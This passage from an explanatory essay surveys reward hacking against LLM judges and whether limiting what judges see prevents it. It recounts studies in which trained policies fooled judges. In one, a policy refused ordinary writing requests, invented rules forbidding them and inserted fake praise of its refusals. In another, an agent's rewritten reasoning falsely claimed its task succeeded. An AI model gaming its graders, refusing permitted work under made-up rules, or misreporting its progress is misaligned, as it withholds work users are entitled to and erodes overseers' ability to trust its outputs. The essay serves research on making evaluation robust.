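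Style affected clarity scores most, by 1.185, followed by feasibility scores, by 0.702. The index counts both effects as bias, but the effect on clarity seems easier to justify. Padding an idea with extra words may make it less clear, in which case a lower clarity score is correct. Grander wording is less likely to make an experiment easier to carry out.

Ji and colleagues also had two people check whether the style-only rewrites had changed the ideas. Even for simple paraphrases, they thought quality had changed in 5% of pairs. For the most heavily promotional rewrites, they thought the substance had changed in five of 40 pairs and the quality in seven, so they saw a change in quality without a change in substance in at least two pairs. The new presentation may have improved or damaged those ideas, or the promotional language may have influenced the people as it influences the judges. Their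 ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because the ratings are themselves the measure of quality.

Making a judge ignore style would not solve the problem. One judge in the study had a style sensitivity of only 0.078 when given background literature on the general field. But it never scored the version with stronger substance higher in the comparisons testing this, apparently because it gave nearly everything the same score. A judge that gives every output the same score can't be manipulated, but it is also useless. Ji and colleagues therefore consider style sensitivity alongside how often the judge prefers better substance and how often it still does so when the weaker idea is worded more persuasively.

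The definition also excludes changes that improve the work a little but raise the score a lot, because the quality does rise. Such changes are common, and training would still reward them too much. Detecting them requires measuring how much the quality rose, which is harder than finding out whether it rose.

### A policy that deceived stronger judges

Some cases of manipulation are clear even when people disagree about the finer points of quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes one from an experiment by researchers at Meta and Yale that included creative writing.

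The researchers used a relatively strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge, whose scores stood in for true quality. It scored a large set of responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges supplied the rewards for training three policies with GRPO. The reference judge then scored the policies on 1,000 prompts that were not in their training data.

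The smaller non-reasoning judges gave a score straight away, while the smaller reasoning judges first wrote out their thinking, which they had learned to do from the reference judge's written reasoning. The two kinds performed similarly on a fixed set of responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the largest non-reasoning judge reached 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters reached 89.3.

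In training, however, with non-reasoning judges of every size, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for moving too far from the original policy did not prevent it.

Rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting the non-reasoning judges. The reference judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the researchers gave these to the largest non-reasoning judge both while training it and while using it to train policies. Its agreement with the reference judge rose to 89.7, slightly above that of the reasoning judge, but the policies still exploited it in much the same way. Agreement on ordinary responses therefore did not predict how well a judge would resist exploitation in training, probably because the fixed test set contained few of the unusual responses that the policies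 learned to write.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. When the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to deceive the reference judge too. It refused ordinary writing requests, invented rules that supposedly forbade them, and added praise for its own refusals, presented as if it came from outside the response. They found this strategy throughout the more than 100 examples they inspected. It combined several channels, including false signals about where the response ended, the response's claims about itself, and invented content. A refusal is clearly a poor answer to a harmless request for an essay, even without a theory of literary quality.

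The judges' instructions already told them to give very low marks to outputs designed to win high scores. The researchers tried several stronger warnings about this particular strategy, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, meaning it beat the baseline roughly nine times out of ten. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts, but those use a different baseline, so the gap does not show that creative writing is easier to fake. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs scored highly on both sets of prompts. The other two policies trained with scoring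 judges did not do as well on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to differences between the original models.

The reasoning judges' apparent success also depended on learning from the reference judge's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without it led to the same kind of reward hacking as the non-reasoning ones. Imitating the reference judge's reasoning may also have reproduced its weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to deceive the small judge could also deceive the large one. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which suggests that other models share at least some of those weaknesses. A stronger judge exposed the exploitation of the non-reasoning judges, but it gave high scores to the deceptive outputs of policies trained with reasoning judges. The researchers discovered this deception only by reading the outputs themselves.

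## The argument that no restriction can work

If a policy can deceive even strong judges with what it writes, one response is to let them read less of it. For qualities that depend on the whole output, though, there is a general argument that this cannot succeed:

1. The quality depends on the whole output.
2. An accurate judge therefore needs a sufficient view, which never looks the same for two outputs of different quality.
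3. Any sufficient view carries a channel through which a policy can manipulate the judge.
4. Training finds the channel and uses it.

If all four claims are true, every restriction leaves the judge either inaccurate or open to manipulation.

To put this formally, let q(x) be the quality of an output x, and let r(x) be the view that a restriction r produces from it. The judge J sees only the view, so its score is J(r(x)). The view is sufficient if, for every pair of outputs x and x′,

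r(x) = r(x′) implies q(x) = q(x′)

and the judge is safe from manipulation if

J(r(x′)) > J(r(x)) implies q(x′) > q(x)

The argument claims that no restriction can meet the first condition while leaving a real judge that meets the second.

### A story made of three bits

Suppose a story opens by telling the reader what a locked drawer holds, either a letter or a revolver. At the end, someone opens the drawer and finds one or the other. The story is good only if the opening and the ending match. The writer tosses one coin to choose the opening and another to choose the ending. The writer also closes a fifth of the stories with a flourish, a sentence such as "And so every thread was tied", which wins the judge's approval but doesn't improve the story.

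A judge that sees only the setup or only the ending has to guess and is right 50% of the time. A judge that sees both, without the flourish, can be right every time. If the judge reads the whole story and accepts anything with the flourish, its accuracy is 90%, because it wrongly accepts the mismatched half of the fifth of stories that contain it. The flourish is a separate sentence, so deleting it here removes nothing the judge needs.

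The flourish may instead lie in the wording of the ending. The last line might be "He lifted out the thing that had weighed on him for thirty years, though it weighed no more than a breath." The line doesn't name the object, but a reader understands that it is the letter. A rule that deleted ornamental language would also delete the ending, and the judge would again have to guess.

### What no judge can recover

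The claim that an accurate judge needs a sufficient view is sound if "accurate" means right about every possible output. When two outputs of different quality produce the same view, the judge receives identical input and has to treat them alike, so it cannot be reliably right about both. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, generalises this:

I(q(x); J(r(x))) ≤ I(q(x); r(x))

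Here *I* stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. In the story, the setup alone provides 0 bits about whether the two objects match, while the setup and ending together provide 1 bit. A more capable judge may use more of the information it sees, but it can't recover what the restriction removed.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) applied the same reasoning to the source material an answer should respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot. The same reply would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned prices,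 so the judge could not have detected the mistake from the reply alone.

Better judges did not make up for the missing material. On one set of human-labeled claims, Kumar and his co-authors measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so that 0.5 is chance. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. These figures fit the inequality but don't establish a fixed limit, since a judge can also draw on general knowledge. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers derived from their theory failed. They also found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source caught 98% as many errors as it did with all of it.

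A judge can do well on ordinary outputs even if its view is not sufficient. Suppose prompts now supply the setup, and 90% of them put a letter in the drawer, while the policy still chooses the ending by tossing a coin. A judge that sees only the ending, accepts letters and rejects revolvers is right 90% of the time. Training against it teaches the policy to end every story with a letter. The share of good stories rises from 50% to 90%, but every story that opens with a revolver is now bad. In those stories, the policy manipulates the judge without any flourish, because changing a revolver to a letter in the final scene raises the score and ruins the story.

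### A sufficient view with nothing to manipulate

The argument wrongly assumes that a view sufficient for judging quality must also leave a channel for manipulation. Suppose the restriction computes the quality itself, so that r(x) = q(x). For the story, the view is then a single bit, which is 1 if the setup and the ending match and 0 if they don't. This view is sufficient by definition, and a judge that returns the bit as its score is safe because the score can rise only if the quality rises. One bit can state a quality that depends on the whole story, just as one bit can state whether the sum of a string of digits is even, which depends on every digit.

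A view can contain more than the quality and still be safe. A judge that sees only whether the setup and the ending each contain a letter or a revolver might score two letters above two revolvers. This would be a channel, because the policy could raise its score by changing the object in both places without improving the story. But there are only four possible views, so a designer can test the judge on all of them and correct any mistake. A designer can't do this for a view that includes even one free sentence, because there are far too many possible sentences.

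A defender of the argument can retreat to the weaker claim that every sufficient view anyone can produce in practice contains a channel for manipulation. Something has to read the whole story to check whether the setup and the ending match, and the policy may be able to mislead that reader instead of the judge.

### The regress of readers

Suppose one model reads the story and reports the setup and the ending, and the judge sees only this report. The judge no longer sees the flourish, but the flourish might lead the first model to report that the setup and ending match when they don't. A designer could add a second model to check the first. If the checker reads the story, the same text can mislead it. If it sees only the report, it can't tell a true report from a false one that looks the same. The same problem arises with every further checker, so adding more does not solve it.

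The regress ends with a reader whose report no irrelevant text can change, and a program can fully meet this standard. If the policy has to name the two objects in labelled fields, a few lines of code can compare them, and the rest of the output can't affect the result. This is enough in arithmetic, because the number in the box is the answer the user wanted. With a story, the policy could fill in matching fields and then write an ending that contradicts them. The program would have to find the objects in the story itself, and it would miss the letter in a line that never names it.

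A model can handle such a line if it is asked a narrow question, like whether the final scene reveals a letter or a revolver, because general praise for the story favors neither answer. To win an undeserved reward, the policy has to make the model mistake one object for the other, and it is usually easier to write the right object.

Narrow questions do not end the regress, but their effect depends heavily on which model answers them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions. A judge decided separately whether each response met each item on a checklist for that question. At regular intervals, the researchers took the items that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from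 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. The most common, about a third of all cases, was to credit an item that required two things when the response contained only one. Splitting such items in two might have prevented some of these errors. But the checklists did not fully capture overall quality, so even correct answers to every item would not have been enough. When the stronger judge was used in training, graders with the checklists preferred the trained policy, while graders without them preferred the original model. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

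*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tried to learn a view of each response that contains little except its quality. The judge compresses each response into a set of numbers. Training rewards it for keeping information about which responses people prefer and penalises it for keeping other information about the text. In this compressed form, responses that exploited a judge were outliers. Penalising outliers while training the policy improved the results further, which suggests that compression alone had not prevented every kind of exploitation. The compressing model still reads the whole response, so a policy can try to exploit that model too.

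### Whether training finds the channel

A channel does harm only if the policy produces text that uses it and the judge rewards that text often enough. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern took hold if it started below 1.92 undeserved rewards per training step. One judge accepted each test pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy trained against that judge learned to exploit it.

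However, low exposure at the start does not provide lasting protection. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted one pattern that the policy produced often and another that it produced less often but that the judge accepted more readily. The frequent pattern took hold first, but in three of them the other had replaced it by step 300, despite a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once most answers contain the same exploit, the average reward in each group approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit. Only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can then earn an advantage, so continued training moves the policy towards flaws that it rarely used at first.

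The damage also varies with the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on word problems, with judges that saw the problem and the full solution but no reference answer. Wang measured how far each judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The results for the smaller policy, with three judges from the same family, were:

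| Judge size (parameters) | Rise in wrong answers accepted | Policy's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 33% to 9% |
| 3 billion | 0.82 | 33% to 25% |
| 7 billion | 0.37 | 33% to 33% |

The policy still manipulated the largest judge, but it did not get worse while doing so. One solution that this judge accepted from a larger policy was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. Size did not reliably predict a judge's score across model families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 on the same measure.

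Designers can also limit the optimisation without changing what the judge sees. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy trained on arithmetic against a small judge that saw the true answer along with the policy's response and reasoning. Without limits, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy prevented excessive hacking. So did steering training away from regions where small changes to the policy alter the reward sharply, and this second method gave better final accuracy. Such limits may not help in every setting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* left out a penalty for moving away from the original policy because the researchers had not found that it improved performance.

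### No imperfect score is safe from unlimited optimisation

Some mathematical results support a stricter conclusion, that an imperfect score is unsafe if optimisation has no limits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a substitute for it hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Write V(π) for the average true quality of a policy's outputs and S(π) for their average score. The pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

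V(π) < V(π′) and S(π) > S(π′)

Their main theorem applies when there are finitely many situations and actions, and the reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The set of available policies must contain an open set, which means that for at least one policy, any small change to its action probabilities gives another available policy. Each reward must also score at least some policies differently. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order.

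This is a very demanding standard, because policies can mix kinds of output. Suppose readers rate three kinds of story at 0, 1 and 2, and a judge scores them at 0, 1 and 3. The judge ranks every pair of stories correctly. But a policy that writes the best kind 40% of the time and the worst kind 60% of the time averages 0.8 in quality and 1.2 in score, while a policy that always writes the middle kind averages 1 in both. The worse policy gets the higher average score, so the judge's scores need the right spacing as well as the right order.

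Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that nearly always make the same choice, doesn't help, because these sets also contain open sets. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful substitute is always unhackable without ranking every policy identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second theorem by adding the requirement that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on a single line.

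A real language model can't adjust the probability of every word after every possible text independently, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. The theorem may therefore not apply in practice, but that doesn't show that a particular judge is safe. Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because their definition includes cases that training is unlikely to reach, such as a complex behaviour with excellent results and a low score.

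The theorem applies equally to a judge that reads everything, so it is not an objection to restriction in particular. It also does not rule out the view r = q, since a score equal to the quality ranks every policy correctly. An example from Skalse and colleagues shows that an omission can be safe. A robot cleans some of three equally valuable rooms, and the substitute reward ignores the kitchen. If the robot makes fixed choices, this reward is unhackable. If the reward also ignores the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the kitchen and the bedroom. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing kept in.

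Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. They start from five axioms:

- Quality has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The policy's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The policy has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- The number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools that the policy can combine.

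Only a separate result about tool use needs the last axiom. For the main result, they also assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the policy responds partly to the score and partly to true quality. If λ is the score's share of this influence, between 0 and 1, the policy behaves as if it gave each dimension the weight

- λ × (weight in the score) + (1 − λ) × (true weight), if the evaluation covers it
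- (1 − λ) × (true weight), if it does not

They prove that the policy never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered dimension, typically puts in less, and always achieves lower total quality than it could have.

The loss is inevitable under these assumptions, but it may be small. Suppose consistency and emotional depth matter equally in a story, and quality in each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The score measures only consistency, and weights it correctly. If λ is 0.5, the policy spends 80% of its effort on consistency instead of the ideal 50%, and total quality is 5% below its maximum. If λ is 0.9, total quality is 23% below its maximum.

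Wang and Huang consider the objection that one holistic score could cover everything. They reply that a single number gives feedback on only one dimension and leaves the others uncontrolled. This reply fails if the score equals total quality (r = q), because the only changes left uncontrolled are then those that don't affect the total. In their own formula, the score's weights would equal the true weights in every dimension, so the policy's weights would be correct and the distortion would vanish. Their result applies to judges that leave out some dimensions of quality. A restriction can easily cause such omissions but does not have to.

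### Whether a restriction prevents more hacking than it costs

Designers usually have to decide whether a restriction prevents enough hacking to justify the loss in accuracy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. A restriction may remove some bias, but it may create new errors by hiding relevant text. The effect on training depends on which errors a policy can exploit.

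The story shows how different the outcomes can be. Suppose the flourish, when present, always lies in the wording of the ending, so that deleting it deletes the ending as well. As before, it appears in a fifth of the stories. Three designs then have the same accuracy at the start:

| Design | Accuracy at the start | Errors | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge reads the whole story and accepts any flourish | 90% | Accepts bad stories | Adding the flourish |
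| A rule deletes the flourish, and the judge accepts stories with no ending | 90% | Accepts bad stories | Putting the ending in the flourish |
| A rule deletes the flourish, and the judge rejects stories with no ending | 90% | Rejects good stories | Stating a matching ending plainly |

A policy can earn full marks without matching the ending to the setup under either of the first two designs, but not under the last. A test on a fixed set of stories would give all three designs the same accuracy, so it couldn't show which is safe. Under the safe design, though, the policy stops writing endings that work by implication, including good ones, which may be among the best in real fiction.

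Hiding relevant material from a judge can make its feedback worse than no feedback. Kumar and his co-authors had models use a judge's comments to revise their responses to detailed instructions. When the judge saw the response but not the instructions, the share of requirements that the responses met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without any comments, it rose to 87%. Each further round of comments from the uninformed judge lowered the results again. This is an extreme case, because the judge could not see the task itself, and the experiment tested revision rather than training.

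*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar trade-off in image classifiers. A classifier is too sensitive if it answers differently after a small change that leaves an image's correct label the same. It is too invariant if it gives the same answer after a small change that alters the correct label. A common defence against oversensitivity is to train classifiers to ignore all changes below a certain size. But altering 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a classifier that ignores changes of that size will still answer 3.

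A classifier with a mathematical proof of robustness can still mislabel altered images. One was proven to keep its original label for at least 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. Tramèr and colleagues made 100 altered images within that limit and asked people what digits they saw. The classifier agreed with the original labels on 96% of the images, but with the people on only 63%. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, it agreed with the people on 12%. The proof was correct, but many of the changes it covered turned one digit into another.

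A restriction makes a judge ignore whatever it removes, which is a risk when the removed part affects quality. Removing only a story's flourish improves the judge, but removing the ending too makes it give the same score to good and bad stories that differ only in their endings. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a program could label any image by finding the nearest labeled example. By the same reasoning, designing a restriction that removes every irrelevant difference and no relevant one would require solving most of the judging problem.

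A designer can still remove some differences without solving the whole problem. Slightly rotating or shifting a digit doesn't change what it is. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers on such variations, and these classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered images. But the ones also trained to ignore large changes still did worse than a classifier with no defence. Deleting a stock closing sentence from a story is a comparable step. The designer has to know that the sentence never matters, which is much easier than knowing what makes an ending good.

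## When a judge does better by discounting information

Deleting a feature of an output gives it no weight in the judge's score. A designer can also keep the feature and give it less weight. Economists and computer scientists have studied this choice for evaluators such as banks, schools and search engines, whose rules people learn to game. In what computer scientists call strategic classification, an evaluator commits to a rule, and people then change their features, usually with some effort or expense, to get a better result.

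### A weight between full trust and removal

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a search engine that ranks websites by their text and metadata. Owners can adjust both to rank higher, and some are more skilled at this or more willing to do it. The more the ranking depends on this evidence, the more owners gain by manipulating it, and the less it reveals about quality.

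In their model, the evaluator multiplies the evidence by a weight w to get the score. In the simplest case, the evidence is q + wg, where q is quality and g is gaming ability. Suppose that q and g are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The error in the score is then

w(q + wg) − q = −(1 − w)q + w²g

Squaring this and averaging removes the product of q and g, because they are independent, which leaves

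mean squared error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The error is 1 if the judge ignores the evidence (w = 0), and also if it trusts the evidence fully (w = 1), because gaming then adds as much variation as quality does. Every weight in between gives a smaller error. The minimum error is about 0.289, at a weight of about 0.59, where 2w³ + w = 1.

A designer who kept refitting the judge to new data would settle on a different weight. When the current weight is w, the best linear prediction of quality multiplies the evidence by 1 ÷ (1 + w²). Starting from full trust, a weight of 1, the designer would switch to 0.5. Gaming would then decline, so the best weight for the next data would be 0.8, and for the data after that 0.61. The weight would eventually settle at about 0.68, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point, and the error there would be about 0.318.

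The total error is the error that would remain even if the judge made the best linear use of the evidence, plus any error that comes from using the evidence in another way.

| Weight | Error from gamed evidence | Error from how the judge uses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a weight of 0.68, the judge is making the best use of the evidence it has, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. But it reduces gaming, so the total error falls. Frankel and Kartik proved that, among linear rules, the best weight is below every positive fixed point, even if quality and gaming ability are correlated.

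The best weight is 0.59, but when it is in use, a weight of about 0.74 would fit the data better. Switching to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.258 if nobody reacted, but once people adapted, the error would rise to about 0.37. The designer therefore has to commit to 0.59 and keep it even when the data seem to show that the judge is too cautious.

How much discounting helps depends on how easy gaming is. If gaming shifts the evidence ten times as far, the error becomes (1 − w)² + 100w⁴. The best weight falls to about 0.16 and the error rises to about 0.77, while full trust gives an error of 100. Ignoring the evidence still gives an error of 1, so removing an easily gamed feature adds little error compared with the best discount.

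Two of the model's assumptions matter for judges of writing. The first is that gaming ability varies. If everyone gamed equally, the evaluator could subtract the same amount from everyone and lose no information. GRPO makes a similar correction when it subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any inflation that every answer shares. Manipulation does damage when some answers in the group gain more from it than others.

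The second is that gaming ability has no value in itself. In an essay, though, skill in presentation is part of what makes the work good. Frankel and Kartik also consider an evaluator who wants to measure a mixture of the two traits. If the ease of gaming is unchanged and the traits are uncorrelated, discounting below the fixed point helps only when gaming ability makes up less than about 38% of the mixture. Above that, the best rule responds to the evidence more strongly than the fixed point does.

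### A pass mark that allows for faking

Some judges only approve or reject. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests of this kind, such as emissions tests that carmakers can cheat with devices that reduce pollution only during the test. In the paper's model, everyone can fake a higher quality at a known cost that grows with the size of the lie.

Suppose that quality is spread evenly from −3 to 2 and the evaluator wants to approve anyone at 0 or above. Approval adds 1 to the tested person's payoff, and each point of faking subtracts 1. With a pass mark of 0, everyone between −1 and 0 gains by faking a pass, so the evaluator approves people it wants to reject. A pass mark of 1 works perfectly, because anyone at 0 or above can reach it by faking at most 1 point, while anyone below 0 would lose more by faking than they would gain from approval. Those between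 0 and 1 have to fake to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that optimal tests depend on it.

When faking is easier, errors become unavoidable. If it takes 0.4 units of effort per point, someone just below 0 can reach even the highest possible pass mark, 2, with little more than 0.8, which is less than passing is worth. The best test therefore gives such people a nearly 20% chance of passing honestly, so that they gain nothing by faking. If faking takes less than 0.25 per point, the test must sometimes refuse even people who deserve approval. If it takes no effort, the test conveys no information unless the evaluator can detect faking.

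This is discouraging for judges of text, since a policy can often add flattery or false claims with almost no effort. A raised pass mark also has a disadvantage in training that Perez-Richet and Skreta's model leaves out. Their evaluator cares only about approving the right cases, but training reinforces whatever wins approval, so it would teach a policy to exaggerate even when its work is good.

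### Which kinds of effort a score can reward

In both models, people can change the evidence but not their underlying quality. Training, however, is meant to improve quality, so a score has to reward real work more than gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when this is possible.

They imagine a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. The student gains most by cheating if only the test counts, or by copying if only the homework counts. But if each counts for half the grade, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying raises the grade most as long as the test counts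 for between a third and two thirds of it.

Hiding the homework from the teacher would therefore remove the incentive to study, even though the homework is easy to game. A judge of essays might face a similar choice between seeing an essay's reasoning and seeing its sources. Real research could improve both, while inventing sources only makes the evidence look better and making confident assertions only makes the reasoning look better. If the judge saw just one of them, it might reward faking that one, which is easier than doing the research.

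Adjusting the weights does not always work. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, the student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks, and use the remaining 12 minutes to cheat more. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if such a swap is possible, no rule that rewards higher marks can make the student only study. They also prove that if any such rule can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. A rule that nobody can influence also fails, because it gives people no reason to improve.

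Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator already knows which activities count as real work. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) examines what that knowledge requires. An employer may notice that good programmers contribute more to open-source projects. The same data could arise because contributing makes people better programmers or because good programmers simply contribute more. Rewarding contributions improves the applicants in the first case, but in the second it may produce more contributions without more skill.

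They prove that finding rules that reward improvement involves discovering causes. Suppose that two features are directly linked, but nobody knows which affects the other, and that changing a cause can always improve its effect. A designer looks for a rule that improves the second feature when people can change only the first. Such a rule exists if and only if the first feature affects the second, so a method that always solved the designer's problem would reveal the direction of every such link.

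A judge can still use some features that don't cause quality. Miller and colleagues give an example in which rewarding a symptom of quality produces improvement, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than changing the symptom alone. A designer of an AI judge can also answer some causal questions by editing a text and asking people whether it has improved, which is much easier than changing a job applicant's history. But when quality depends on the whole text, the result for one story may not apply to another.

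### How far the models fit a trained policy

Discounting the whole score equally has almost no effect in GRPO. Multiplying every reward by 0.59 also multiplies the group's average and standard deviation by 0.59, so the advantages hardly change. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same point about the student in their model, who has a fixed amount of time and responds only to the relative weights. A designer would therefore have to discount a channel relative to other evidence. Frankel and Kartik similarly suggest that credit scores should rely less on the features that borrowers can most easily manipulate.

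The effort that gaming takes is harder to translate to an AI policy. Wang and Huang suggest testing whether a policy behaves as if it had a limited budget of effort, by varying the number of tokens (pieces of text) available to it and checking whether its choices are consistent. The idea of a budget is less convincing when a false claim takes no more tokens than a true one. A penalty for moving away from the original policy can also limit gaming.

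With such a penalty, the best reward can be one that exaggerates true differences in quality. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the rewards equal these values and the penalty is moderate, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%. Under the same penalty, rewards of 0 and 3 raise that share to 69% and increase the average value to the user from 1.23 to 1.69.

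Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards are capped, the best scheme gives the maximum reward to every answer above a certain quality and nothing to those below it. They cap rewards because larger ones can encourage reward hacking. Their designer also commits to a reward that differs from true quality, but does so to overcome the policy's existing habits rather than to discourage gaming.

Commitment is easier with an AI judge than with a bank or a school, because a developer can leave the judge unchanged throughout a training run. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats frozen weights and a fixed reward model as the machine-learning equivalent of a credible promise. But if the developer retrains the judge after each run to predict quality as accurately as possible, they give up that commitment and may drift towards the fixed point.

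*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that an evaluator who retrains often, updating faster than the people being evaluated, can end up responding to them instead of the other way round. In some of the paper's settings, both sides did better this way, so a frozen judge is not always the best choice.

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, the commitment only has to fix the test in advance, and the evaluator can then make whatever decision looks best. For an AI judge, a fixed restriction on what it sees could serve as the test. This may be more reliable than telling a language model to underrate evidence it can see, since the model might not apply the same discount every time.

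The models fit least well in their assumptions about what people know. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator knows how each activity affects each feature, and the student knows the grading rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by allowing for people who do not fully understand the rule or what causes what. A policy may start with no knowledge of the rule and learn about it only through its rewards.

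A designer can improve on the fixed point without knowing exactly how easy gaming is. In the numerical case, any weight between about 0.49 and 0.68 does better. But the designer has to know that the channel exists and be able to measure it separately from the rest of the text. A designer could give a stock closing sentence its own weight, but when the flourish is also the line that reveals the letter in the drawer, discounting the flourish also discounts the revelation.

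## Removing, summarising or rewriting what the judge reads

A designer who cannot separate a channel from the rest of the text to discount it can still change the text before the judge reads it. The simplest change is to remove a part, such as an agent's written reasoning. The designer can also replace the text with a summary, or have a model rewrite it in a plain, uniform style. In both cases, a program or model must read the full output and pass the new version to the judge. The policy may then learn to mislead this intermediary instead of the judge.

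### Hiding an agent's reasoning

An AI agent that works on websites repeatedly views the page, writes some reasoning and takes an action, such as clicking a button. Judges often read the whole record to decide whether the agent completed its task. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests how much the reasoning alone can change the verdict. In one example, the user wanted a hot-spring package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked on March 31. The agent had written only that it needed to select March 30, and the judge noticed the wrong date. The researchers then edited the reasoning to state that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed it. The judge passed the attempt, although the record still contained the click on March 31.

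The researchers collected 800 records from 659 tasks and had a language model rewrite the reasoning in five ways, leaving every page view and action unchanged. Nine models then judged the records. Inventing progress had the largest effect, increasing the rate at which GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted failed attempts by 20 to 30 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the reported changes imply a rise from about 29% to about 56%. More confident wording with no new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. A judge's accuracy on the original records did not predict how well it would resist the rewrites.

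Removing the agent's reasoning completely prevents manipulation through it, but the reasoning also helps a judge evaluate an honest agent. When the researchers removed unaltered reasoning, many of the judges recognised fewer successful attempts. Recall, the share of successful attempts that a judge accepts, fell most for o4-mini, by about 13 points. The researchers think the judges misread actions that came without an explanation. For example, an action may consist only of typing into box 1604, and the reasoning explains what that box is for.

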